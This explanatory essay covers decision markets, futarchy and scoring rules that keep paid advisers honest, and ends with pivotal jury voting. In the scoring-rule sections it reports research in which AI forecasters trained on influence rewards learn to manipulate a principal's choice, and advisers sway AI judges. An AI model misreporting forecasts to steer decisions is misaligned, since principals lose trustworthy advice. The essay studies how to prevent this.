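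These remedies work only if the decision maker controls the event named in the contract. Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised the case of Tesla, where a war or a hostile takeover might remove Elon Musk and also ruin the share price. Hanson answered that the market should be about whether the board approves Musk's dismissal, since the board controls that. One commenter replied that a corporate raider might replace the board too.

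Organisations often want advice long before the decision. They could run a separate market for each combination of a decision and possible common causes, but ten yes-or-no causes would need 1,024 markets for every option. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander suggests a method that needs fewer markets. Traders bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision, and these bets pay out whatever the decision is.

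In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election. The Democrats would produce three percentage points more growth than the Republicans whether or not this happens, but oil makes a Republican victory more likely.

| Growth | Democrat wins | Republican wins | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If someone strikes oil | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| If nobody does | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
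| Today's conditional price | 5.31% | 3.88% | 1.44 points |
| Today's bet on the election-eve price | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

The bet on the later price weights each case by its probability, as the adjustment formula requires, and nobody has to identify oil as the common cause. Alexander accepts that voters may still act on private knowledge that no price reflects, for example if many have noticed that they are personally doing well.

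Letting the market make the decision has another weakness. If coin B always lands tails, traders know on the last day that the market won't choose it and that the exchange will refund every bet on it. They then have little reason to push its price all the way to zero, so the price may be a bad guide to the coin. An election avoids most of this problem because either candidate can still win.

### Who pushes an option into first place?

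Defenders of futarchy have another reply to the coin example, which doesn't depend on prices being accurate. A trader can safely overpay for an option only while it is likely to lose. Suppose a market on treatments for a cancer patient includes amputating the left leg, and there is a 1% chance that tomorrow's scans will show this to be the best treatment. Buying the amputation contract today is nearly free, because the exchange will probably refund it, so its price may be far too high. But if amputation were about to win before the scans, the contract's owners would sell to avoid holding a bet on a useless operation.

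On this view, the price of a trailing option may be meaningless, but nobody should push an option into first place without believing that it deserves to be there. Because that trader created the lead, it gives them no evidence that someone else has learned something good about the option. Critics accept this for a final bidder who knows that nobody else will trade, but they worry that everyone would then wait until the last second.

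The argument is strong when the closing time is known, but weaker otherwise. In a second version of the coin game, a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn each day. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 everyone learns what kind of coin B is, and otherwise nothing happens. The close and the news are equally likely to come first. If B leads until one of these happens, a contract on it stands in 79.5% of cases and wins in 59%, so it breaks even at 74 cents. B therefore leads even if the market closes before the news, even though A would then be the better choice. Hanson agrees that the price is biased here right up to the decision.

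Now suppose coin B has only a 30% chance of always landing heads. If B always led before the news, its contract would be worth 46 cents, too little for B to lead. If B never led before the news, its contract would stand only after good news, so it would be worth $1. The price therefore settles near 60 cents, where buyers break even if B leads on 40% of the days before the news. A trader who pushes B into first place on one of those days doesn't have to believe B is the better coin, because the news may still arrive before the close.

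The flipped coin then lands heads 60% of the time overall, the same as if coin B didn't exist, so the selection effect cancels the whole benefit of having a second option. Someone who ignored B until the news came would win 66% of the time.

Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each possible closing time, with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. A bet on coin B then stands only if the market chooses B at that moment, so later news can't inflate the bet's price.

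### Correlations that traders create

Hanson's remedies deal with information that comes from outside the market. A more recent objection is that traders can create the correlation themselves. Suppose a futarchy considers spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders expect the market to approve it only in good times, approval is evidence that the economy is doing well. This raises the value of the contract conditional on approval, just as the loss-making project looked attractive because directors approved it in good times. Conversely, a useful bailout could fail because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

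Since the traders also determine the decision, their shared belief could sustain itself, and acting on it could even be profitable. Without that belief, a trader with private news of bad times would have to bet against both options and tie up money in bets the exchange will refund. If everyone expects bad times to bring rejection, she can put all her money into the rejection market. A trader who prices the statue by its effect alone sells approval contracts too cheaply and loses money in good times.

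This objection is much weaker if the market closes at a known time and the decision follows immediately from the final prices. The last traders can see both prices, so they know which option is winning and learn nothing more from approval. Take the loss-making project again, which is worth 0.9 in good times against 1 for rejecting it. Suppose traders have already learned from the prices that times are good, approval leads at 0.90, and rejection trades at 0.85. A trader with enough money can buy rejection contracts until their price passes 0.90. The project is then rejected, her contracts are worth 1 each, and she profits from overturning the approval that traders expected.

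If the prices reveal nothing about the times, approval can't depend on the times either, and the two expectations agree.

The objection still holds when no single trader can overturn the leading option. Someone who can afford only a few rejection contracts at 0.85 will probably get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out that a trader could earn 4% in a savings account instead, so even a bet with no risk has a cost. The belief could also persist if traders submit sealed orders or if the decision depends on an average price over several days, because in both cases they commit before seeing everything that will determine the result. A self-sustaining belief is therefore a realistic risk in small or badly timed markets, but the argument doesn't show that it would be normal in a large market with a clear close.

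### Choosing at random

Choosing at random breaks the link between the decision and everything else, but what traders should bet on depends on which bets stand. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker does whatever seems best, which can include following the prices. On a 20, the decision maker flips a coin to decide and the bets stand. Traders gain or lose money only when the choice was random, so they should bet on the causal expectation.

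Overcoming Bias suggests a less costly method, in which an organisation randomly rejects 5% of the changes it was about to accept, since skipping a good change usually costs less than making a bad one. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the example of the loss-making project shows that they would. Suppose that, apart from the random choices, approval remains four times as likely in good times as in bad.

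| Design | Price with approval | Price with rejection | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No random choice | 0.800 | 0.600 | +0.200 |
| A coin decides 5% of cases, and bets on the chosen option always stand | 0.793 | 0.608 | +0.185 |
| Random rejection of 5% of approvals, and bets on the chosen option always stand | 0.800 | 0.614 | +0.186 |
| Random rejection of 5% of approvals, and bets on rejection stand only if it was random | 0.800 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
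| A coin decides 5% of cases, and bets stand only then | 0.650 | 0.750 | −0.100 |

The project's actual effect is −0.1. If ordinary decisions settle bets as well as random ones, a few random decisions hardly change the price, and the organisation would have to decide more than two-thirds of all cases at random before the project stopped looking attractive. If only random decisions settle the relevant bets, the comparison is correct even when just 1% of decisions are random. In the fourth row, both prices are based on projects that the organisation was going to approve, 80% of them in good times, so both are too high but the difference between them is correct.

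Critics of futarchy argue that even this fails, because traders will consider how decision makers use the prices. That seems wrong for a trader who cares only about the bet. The exchange refunds the bet whenever someone follows the prices, so those cases can't affect the bet's value.

The objection is stronger when a trader cares about the decision itself. Suppose a contractor wants a public contract, a coin decides 1% of cases, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. By holding its price up, the contractor can win the contract 79.2% of the time, but its bets stand only 0.5% of the time. It could lose about 158 times the contract's value when they stand and still break even on average. Hanson argues that a known wish to distort a price has no effect, because other traders allow for it. But those traders need a reason to bet. If a 50-cent bet is underpriced by 10 cents and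 stands 2.5% of the time, as with Dynomight's die, buying it earns an expected 0.25 cents, or 0.5%. If a coin decides only 1% of cases, buying it earns 0.1%.

Raising the stakes can offset this. In another of Dynomight's designs, an option with a high price always goes ahead. An option with a low price goes ahead one time in ten, and when it does, the bets are multiplied by ten. The expected stake is the same either way, so traders have a reason to bet their true estimates. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because a low price no longer guarantees a refund. But the organisation must sometimes do things it expects to go badly, and traders must be able to cover losses ten times as large.

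Randomizing is easier to accept for some decisions than for others. Dynomight suggests taking 100 proposals for expensive trials, funding a random 5% of them, and using the market prices to select another 10%. Nobody would want NATO to decide on a no-fly zone at random. For elections, Hanson has proposed bets that stand only if the vote is extremely close, so that the winner is nearly random. But the closeness of a vote can itself affect what happens next. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat by encouraging riots, the expected riots would lower the market's estimate for the other candidate, even though a clear result would have avoided them.

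### Ford's markets and later trials

The best evidence from inside a large firm comes from Ford in the 2000s. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) reports a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company. Ford's markets on weekly vehicle sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than its expert forecasters did, although a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. These were ordinary prediction markets, because the bets paid out on the sales figures and didn't depend on any decision.

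Ford's markets on possible new car features were closer to decision markets. Traders bet on whether a feature would attract enough interest if Ford tested it on customers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that high prices were roughly accurate but low and middling ones were far too optimistic. Features whose price fell below its starting level never attracted enough interest.

Some critics of futarchy suspect decision selection bias. For example, an employee might think an in-car vacuum cleaner was a silly idea but reason that, if Ford chose to test it, managers must know something in its favour. However, a price that correctly estimates a feature's success if tested should match the results for the features Ford tested, even if it is too high for the others. If prices were wrong for the tested features, that would therefore be an ordinary forecasting error. The records don't settle whether the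 cause was selection bias or forecasting error. Ford later said that the markets included features it had never shown to customers, and that it may have cancelled those bets instead of paying zero. Counting untested features as failures would make prices look too high even if they were correct estimates of success if tested.

Midway through the experiment, Ford changed the markets into a contest of guessing what other traders thought, because paying out on the real results would have told traders which features it was testing and how customers had responded.

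More recent tests are small. In a rock-paper-scissors match on Manifold, a user called Tumbles locked in a move each round, and traders bet on whether their side would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors. Their side played the option with the highest price and won four rounds to three, a result about as likely with random play. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* scores two markets that predicted the results of personal experiments, one on a work-scheduling method and one on vitamin D. Its author calls the statistics very bad practice.

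Some organisations that issue digital tokens now use futarchy to decide on proposals, by comparing the token's price if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains how a proposer could exploit this by asking for money before an important detail is known. In its example, a $600,000 marketing campaign is worth $1.2 million if it includes a promotion by a major exchange and $100,000 if it doesn't. The promotion has a 20% chance, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if traders expect the campaign to pass only when the promotion is confirmed, they price it as a gain of $600,000.

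As with the trick coin, this is harmless if the market rejects the campaign without the promotion. The organisation loses money on average only if more than 30% of campaigns without the promotion also pass. But the rule still rewards proposers for leaving details open, which makes proposals harder for others to judge.

A commenter on the same page described a real case at Kleros, one of these organisations. While Kleros was cutting costs, someone asked it to hire them as a developer at above-market pay. The direct cost might have been 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because an organisation that hired on political grounds would be worth much less. If passing the proposal would encourage more such requests, most of that discount is a real effect of approval. If it would only reveal that Kleros was already badly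 run, the discount beyond the direct cost is decision selection bias, which in this case would have helped Kleros reject a bad proposal.

According to Overcoming Bias in April 2026, organisations had begun trials of decision markets only in the last few years. Neither the Ford markets nor the later tests compare an organisation's decisions under futarchy with those it would have made otherwise, so the size of decision selection bias in practice is still unknown.

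## Can an adviser be paid so that its forecasts are honest and the best action is taken?

A board that doesn't want to run a market can hire one or a few experts and pay them for accurate forecasts. This works well for events the board can't affect, such as the weather, but less well when the board uses the forecasts to choose between options, because nobody finds out how the rejected options would have turned out.

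### Paying for accuracy

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report maximises the forecaster's expected payment. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. One example is the logarithmic score, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to whatever happened. These payments are negative, so the expert would also need a fixed fee, but a score closer to zero is better. An expert who thinks an event has probability q and reports p expects

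q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

Under a natural-log scoring rule, an expert's expected score is highest when the reported probability equals the expert's belief. An expert who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a score of −0.61 for reporting 70% and −0.76 for reporting 90%.

But an honest expert is paid more for predictable events, scoring 0 on a certainty and −0.69 on the toss of a fair coin. A weather forecaster can't exploit this, but an adviser can if the board uses the forecasts to choose its action.

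### Talking down the better action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) works through an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A principal chooses between two actions, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. The principal always takes the action that an expert forecasts is more likely to succeed, and pays the expert the logarithmic score of the forecast for that action.

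If the expert is honest, the principal takes the better action and the expert's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20% chance but forecasts the worse one honestly, the principal takes the worse action and the expert's expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The lie doesn't lower the expert's score because the better action isn't taken, so the forecast for it can't be tested.

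Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can stop an expert from gaining by misreporting if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without specifying which outcomes are good. With two outcomes, success and failure, an honest expert's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a convex function of the probability of success. If the rule is also symmetric, that function is lowest at 50%. An expert who sees one action with a 50% chance of success and another with a 25% chance therefore gains by reporting the first as below 25%, so that the principal takes the second.

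Decision markets that refund bets on rejected options have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind. Her bet on solar is refunded, so she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic scoring rule.

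Neither example involves a common cause. The evidential and causal expectations agree, and the expert knows them, so the only problem is incentives.

### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

A forecast can also change the outcome directly. Hudson's examples are inflation forecasts, which affect what consumers do, and crime forecasts, which affect where police go. Researchers call this performative prediction.

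Suppose that a published forecast p of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.6p, because the forecast frightens depositors. Only a forecast of 50% matches the probability it produces. But under the logarithmic score, it earns −0.693 on average, while a forecast of 17% earns −0.665. The forecast of 17% is wrong, since the actual probability becomes about 30%, but it scores better because the outcome is easier to predict than at 50%. A forecast of 83% earns the same score and makes a run 70% likely, so an expert paid by this score has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

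One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that action, fixing the action removes the influence. But the expert can now influence which action people take, as in the example with the 50% and 25% actions. The actions must also be described in enough detail that the forecast can't affect the outcome through a choice left unspecified. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecaster could still make him choose a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal.

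### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the principal choose an action at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen. The principal pays the expert the ordinary score for the chosen action, divided by that action's probability of being chosen. The probability then cancels out of the expert's expected payment, which is the same as if the principal took every action and scored every forecast.

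In the example with the 50% and 25% actions, an honest expert expects a total score of −0.69 − 0.56 ≈ −1.26, whatever the probabilities of choosing each action. Claiming that the better action has a 20% chance lowers the expected score to −1.48. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

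They also prove that a market can't give traders this strict incentive if any action has no chance of being taken. For the same reason, no payment rule can fix a market that always refunds bets after a low price.

The price of keeping bad actions unlikely is a very uneven payment. If the worse action has a 1% chance, the expert receives −0.70 in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case the principal multiplies the score by 100, and the expert receives −29 if the action fails or −139 if it succeeds. The average squared scores are 0.48 for the better action and 0.54 for the worse one, so the variance is

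0.48/0.99 + 0.54/0.01 − 1.26² ≈ 53

| Chance of the worse action | Chance of success | Standard deviation of the payment | Worst payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.69 | −2.8 |
| 10% | 47.5% | 2.1 | −14 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 7.3 | −139 |
| 0.1% | 49.98% | 23 | −1,386 |

The expected payment is −1.26 in every row, so an expert who cares only about the average would be indifferent between the rows. Most people would care about the difference, and so would a principal who has to collect 139 from an expert whose forecast was correct.

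*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the same idea into contracts. Suppose the principal has a 1% chance of taking an action. A contract on that action pays $100 if the principal takes it and it succeeds. Traders get no refund if the principal takes a different action, and the most they can lose is the purchase price. A trader who thinks the action would succeed 30% of the time values the contract at its expected payoff, 0.01 × 0.30 × $100 = 30 cents, as in an ordinary market. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this kind in simulations to train artificial agents that each held part of the relevant information.

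### Paying for the result

Another approach drops symmetry and pays the expert more when things go well. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They ask which payments make both the recommendation and the forecast honest.

The payments that work have a simple form. Let m be the expert's forecast of the principal's utility and u the utility that results. Then the payment is

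G(m) + G′(m) · (u − m)

where G is an increasing, convex function and G′ is its slope. On average, this equals the height of a tangent to G, drawn at m and read off at the true expected utility. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the expert does best by making m equal to the true expected utility. And because G is increasing, the action with the highest expected utility pays best.

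For example, if G(m) = m²/2, the payment is m · u − m²/2. The expert in effect buys m shares in the project for m²/2. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, recommending the action with a 50% chance of success and forecasting 0.5 earns the expert 0.125 on average. Recommending the action with a 25% chance earns at most about 0.031 on average.

The principal learns the best action and its expected utility, but gets no reliable forecast of anything else, such as the action's risk. If the payment also strictly rewarded honesty about such details, the expert would sometimes recommend a worse action. With risk, for example, an honest expert would have to earn different amounts for some pairs of actions with the same expected utility. If the principal then slightly improved the action that earned the expert less, the expert would still recommend the other one.

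The principal also learns nothing about the rejected actions and has to express its goals as a number. A board that cares only about profit can easily express its goals this way, but Hudson thinks doing so is often hard. He adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the principal's goals or its ability to report honestly.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

So far the expert has cared only about the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor chooses the hall.

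Suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the move is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only 0.02 in expected logarithmic score by saying 40%, and so does better by lying. Any forecaster who believes the chance is between about 12% and 40% would say 40%.

Boutilier proposes subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the payment. If the mayor pays 0.2 less whenever she chooses the hall, the forecaster no longer cares where the ceremony takes place, and the scoring rule works as usual. But the mayor has to know how large the benefit is. If she subtracts only 0.15, forecasters who believe the chance is between about 25% and 40% still say 40%. Boutilier derives limits on how far a forecaster will misreport when the person paying is unsure of the forecaster's interests. The limits are tighter if the payment falls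 faster as a report moves away from the truth, especially near the point where the decision changes. If the mayor multiplied the score by ten, only forecasters who believe the chance is between about 35% and 40% would misreport.

This solution also requires the mayor to find out whether it rained, regardless of where she held the ceremony. A board that replaces its chief executive can't meet this condition, because it never observes the profit the company would have made under the old one.

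### Forecasting what the principal has seen

If the principal can work out an expert's payment before making a decision, the payment can't depend on that decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a company choosing between two product lines. The principal has a private signal about one of them, such as the result of a small survey, and experts use their own signals to forecast the principal's. The principal scores the forecasts against that signal, then takes the action that looks best, with no need to choose at random.

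Suppose a product line is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each signal about it is right two-thirds of the time. An expert with one favourable signal thinks success is 2/3 likely. The probability that the principal's signal is also favourable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so an honest expert reports 5/9. The principal must know how accurate the signals are to work out the chance of success from this report.

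Wang and Pfeiffer tested this in a simulation with three learning agents and two actions. The agents' combined forecast stabilized after about 5 million rounds. The principal's choices were then as good as those of a statistical model given every signal.

The method assumes that the principal's signal is as informative as the experts' signals and independent of them given the true outcome. If everyone has read the same misleading newspaper article, the method rewards experts for predicting the article's effect. The principal must also score honestly. If the principal has no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profits in return for that expert's signal, or rewarding two experts when their signals agree and penalising blind agreement. Both versions fail if the experts whose signals are used as the answer collude with the others.

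### Setting experts against each other

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two experts and pay each one the difference between their score and the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero. If an expert steers the principal towards a more predictable action, the others' scores rise by the same amount, so the expert gains nothing.

Suppose Ann and Ben both know that one action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. For each action, the principal believes the more optimistic of their forecasts. If Ann alone claims that the better action has a 20% chance, the principal believes Ben and still takes that action, and Ann loses 0.22. If both make this claim, the principal takes the worse action and both get 0. But then Ben could gain 0.22 by telling the truth, so lying together isn't an equilibrium. Ann also loses if she overstates the worse action. If she says it has a 60%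 chance, the principal takes it, and Ben, who said 25%, gains 0.25 at her expense.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and both experts give honest forecasts for it. The principal can also average the forecasts if there are only two experts and its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Any symmetric payment with these properties must be zero-sum, so a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident. With a thousand actions, the principal can find the best one in about ten comparisons by repeatedly asking which half of the list to keep.

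The experts have no strict incentive to be honest about actions that the principal doesn't take. The principal can create that incentive by choosing at random among several good actions. This never requires it to risk a terrible action, but the rule that Chen and colleagues propose does.

The proofs depend on every expert knowing the true probabilities. Suppose Ann knows that one action has a 60% chance of success and the other 10%, while Ben's weaker information suggests 50% and 55%. If Ann is honest, the principal takes the 60% action and she gains only 0.02, because Ben's forecast for it was nearly as good as hers. If she instead matches Ben's 50% forecast for that action, the principal follows his 55% forecast and takes the other one, which only Ann knows is worse. She then gains 0.45, because her forecast for the action taken was 10% and Ben's was 55%.

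Ben could protect himself by forecasting what happens if the principal chooses an action after hearing Ann's forecasts, instead of what the action itself would achieve. This is another case of decision selection bias, with Ann's information as the hidden cause.

Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both experts are copies of one AI model. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, he trained models with rewards for influencing the principal. Without competition, they became more accurate about the actions the principal took but much less accurate about actions in general, and the principal's utility levelled off. With competition, accuracy and utility kept rising, even when random changes to the network gave the two forecasters different predictions. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

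### When the principal knows something the expert doesn't

If the principal uses only the experts' forecasts and a random draw, an expert with the same information usually learns nothing new from its choice. The outcome to expect given that the principal chooses an action is then the same as the outcome to expect from making it choose that action. Chen and colleagues and Hudson write about outcomes "conditional" on an action or when an action "is taken", and the difference doesn't matter in their models. Newcomb's problem is an exception because the choice is evidence about a prediction.

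Honest forecasts may not lead to the best action when the director has private information. In the example of the loss-making project, suppose the director knows whether times are good or bad and, as before, approves the project 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad. The experts know these approval rates but not whether times are good or bad, and the director pays them for accurate forecasts of earnings.

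| Payment | Best forecast with approval | Best forecast without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the option chosen | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two experts scored against each other | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score divided by 0.5, the overall chance of each option | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score divided by the option's chance in the actual times | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Only the last payment gives the causal expectations. An approval in bad times is rare, so it counts four times as much as an approval in good times, which cancels the effect of the director approving more often in good times. The calculation is equivalent to the adjustment formula. The payment works only if the director chooses at random and reports the true chances afterwards. A director who always approves in good times and never in bad times would receive forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, and no weighting could correct them.

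An expert who recommends an action has a similar problem if the director sometimes ignores the advice and then pays nothing. Under the payment m · u − m²/2, the expert earns 0.16 on average for recommending approval and 0.09 for recommending rejection, so the expert recommends approval. Paying the expert on actual earnings, whether or not the director follows the advice, removes this incentive, because the recommendation then affects the expert's pay only by changing what the director does.

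This problem doesn't arise for the weather forecaster because rain doesn't depend on the mayor's decision, and the mayor can add her own knowledge to an honest forecast. Experts who forecast the principal's private signal also avoid it, because their forecasts are checked against that signal. But the principal still has to infer results from signals. If it does this using old records of its own decisions, it can arrive at the figures of 0.8 and 0.6 again.

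### Asking only about what matters

All these methods assume that someone has listed the outcomes to forecast. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask how to pay experts to produce the list. Their example is a company that can keep its old software or install a new system.

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
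| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is better, at 7.6 against 7.45 for the new system. But if the expert reports only the chances of success and failure, and the company values each at the average of its two outcomes, the new system seems better, at 7.75 against 7.4. The company needs to know about major failures, but it doesn't need to know whether a success would meet or exceed the target.

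No payment rule can make a single expert give the simplest sufficient list of categories in every case. The shortest possible list is sometimes sufficient, so it must earn the most, but the expert can then give that list every time without the principal noticing what is missing. Using two experts can solve the problem. One proposes a list, and the other may split its categories further. Both have some reason to keep the list simple, but if a split changes the decision, the proposer pays the other expert a large penalty. The proposer therefore leaves out only details that wouldn't change the decision.

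Hudson and colleagues tried this with AI advisers. In one experiment, a model chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a second model acting as judge. After 400 training steps, it showed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge was still right more than 98.5% of the time. In another, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 decide which of two programs was better without seeing the code. Given a simple request, Opus proposed nearly 14 tests on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Prompts that described the payment scheme gave a better combination of brevity and accuracy than the ordinary prompts.

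The Claude models never played the full game, so this result shows that describing the incentives helps, but not how advisers behave when they face those incentives. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with the actual rewards. Six began proposing fewer tests, and only one became significantly less accurate. The largest models gained little from training.

The experts have to know how the principal decides. If a board knows that a major failure would trigger a penalty clause and the experts don't, the experts may combine major and minor failures into one outcome and lose the one distinction that matters to the board's decision.

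### Paying for advice in words

Much advice is a written report rather than a list of probabilities. An AI judge may read the report, make the decision and later assess whether the advice was good. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that a report should influence the decision but not the assessment that determines its author's pay. For instance, a consultant who recommends a software supplier shouldn't also be able to persuade the judge that the installation went well.

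Della Penna compares the actual assessment with a reference assessment that the adviser's report can't affect directly. The leakage, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assessments give to any event. If payments vary by at most L, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Half of this can come from manipulating the judge and half from giving a biased judge the answer it is already biased towards.

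Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, and without leakage an honest report would earn at least $10 more than any dishonest one. Honesty is then guaranteed to earn the adviser the most if leakage is below 5%. If the adviser could also gain $4 by swaying the decision, leakage must be below 3%. Doubling all payments would make that $4 matter less, but it would also double the reward for manipulating the judge. If leakage is 8% and the adviser could still gain the $4, the principal could use the reference assessment at random in more than 62.5% of cases, as long as the adviser can't predict which ones.

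Della Penna treats the earlier payment schemes as interchangeable ways of creating the $10 advantage. Limiting leakage protects that advantage but doesn't correct a forecast of the wrong thing.

If advisers' pay depends only on the group's decision and its result, each adviser also has less incentive to be honest as the group grows. Suppose each adviser has a 70% chance of being right about some fact, and the group follows the majority. With 11 advisers, one report changes the majority only if the other ten are evenly split, which happens about 10% of the time. With 51 advisers, it happens about 0.14% of the time, so honesty makes almost no difference to anyone's pay. Della Penna's alternative is to pay each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others. Honesty then raises the chance of being paid by about 32 percentage points with 11 advisers and 40 with 51. This works only if the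 advisers don't collude, and it also rewards them for sharing the same mistake.

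## What should a committee member assume about the other votes?

A committee member's vote changes the decision only when it is pivotal, which means that the other votes leave the matter open. If three jurors must agree to convict and one has already voted to acquit, the other two votes can't change the verdict. The cases where a juror's vote is pivotal can differ systematically from the rest, so she needs to consider whether the defendant is guilty given both her evidence and the assumption that her vote is pivotal.

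### Three jurors

Suppose a conviction requires the votes of all three jurors, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each juror has a private signal, such as an impression of a witness, which is independently right 70% of the time. They vote simultaneously. All want the correct verdict and would convict whenever guilt is more likely than not.

Ann's signal says "innocent", so on that signal alone the probability of guilt is 30%. But her vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict. If they vote their signals, both signals say "guilty", and the probability of guilt is

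0.3 × 0.7² / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%

Ann should therefore vote to convict, even though she thinks the defendant is probably innocent.

This may sound like a trick, but the causal expectation gives the same answer without any mention of pivotal votes. If Ann votes to acquit, the defendant goes free, and the verdict is right 70% of the time. If she votes to convict, the other two decide. The jury then convicts a guilty defendant 14.7% of the time and frees an innocent one 63.7% of the time, so it is right 78.4% of the time. The gain of 8.4 points is the 21% chance that her vote is pivotal, multiplied by the 40-point gain in accuracy when it is. In general,

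E[U | do(convict)] − E[U | do(acquit)] = P(pivotal) × (E[U | do(convict), pivotal] − E[U | do(acquit), pivotal])

where "convict" and "acquit" are Ann's votes. The chance of being pivotal affects the size of the difference but not its sign, so Ann can ignore every other case. Her estimate of 30% is correct, but using it to choose a vote is a conditioning mismatch. EDT agrees with CDT here, because Ann knows her signal and her vote carries no further evidence about guilt.

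What a pivotal vote reveals depends on how the others vote.

| How the other two jurors vote | Probability of guilt if Ann is pivotal | Ann's best vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They follow their signals | 70% | Convict |
| They follow "guilty" signals but also convict on 31% of "innocent" ones | 50% | Either |
| They always convict | 30% | Acquit |

The middle row describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no juror can do better by changing only her own voting strategy. The figures assume that the jurors' errors are independent. If the other two jurors both relied on the same witness, whether truthful or mistaken, their signals would count as one and Ann's estimate would be 50%. Panels of AI models with shared errors have the same problem.

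### When voting one's signal goes wrong

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assume that members vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the option that looks best on their own information. Austen-Smith and Banks found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting can be irrational even when all members want the same thing.

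Majority rule avoids the problem in Ann's case. Her vote is then pivotal only if the other two disagree, so their signals cancel out and hers should decide. But this holds only if both kinds of signal are equally reliable. Suppose jurors see a "guilty" signal 90% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if he is innocent. A juror who sees a "guilty" signal puts the probability of guilt at 69%. But the other two are much more likely to split if the defendant is innocent, so when her vote is pivotal, the probability of guilt falls to 46% and she should vote to acquit.

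Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimity rule can produce a high probability of both kinds of error, and that larger juries may convict innocent people more often. This pattern appears with the 70% signals if the jurors play the equilibrium just described, adjusted for jury size.

| Jurors | Innocent convicted: unanimity, everyone votes their signal | Innocent convicted: unanimity, equilibrium | Guilty acquitted: unanimity, equilibrium | Innocent convicted: majority rule |
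| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
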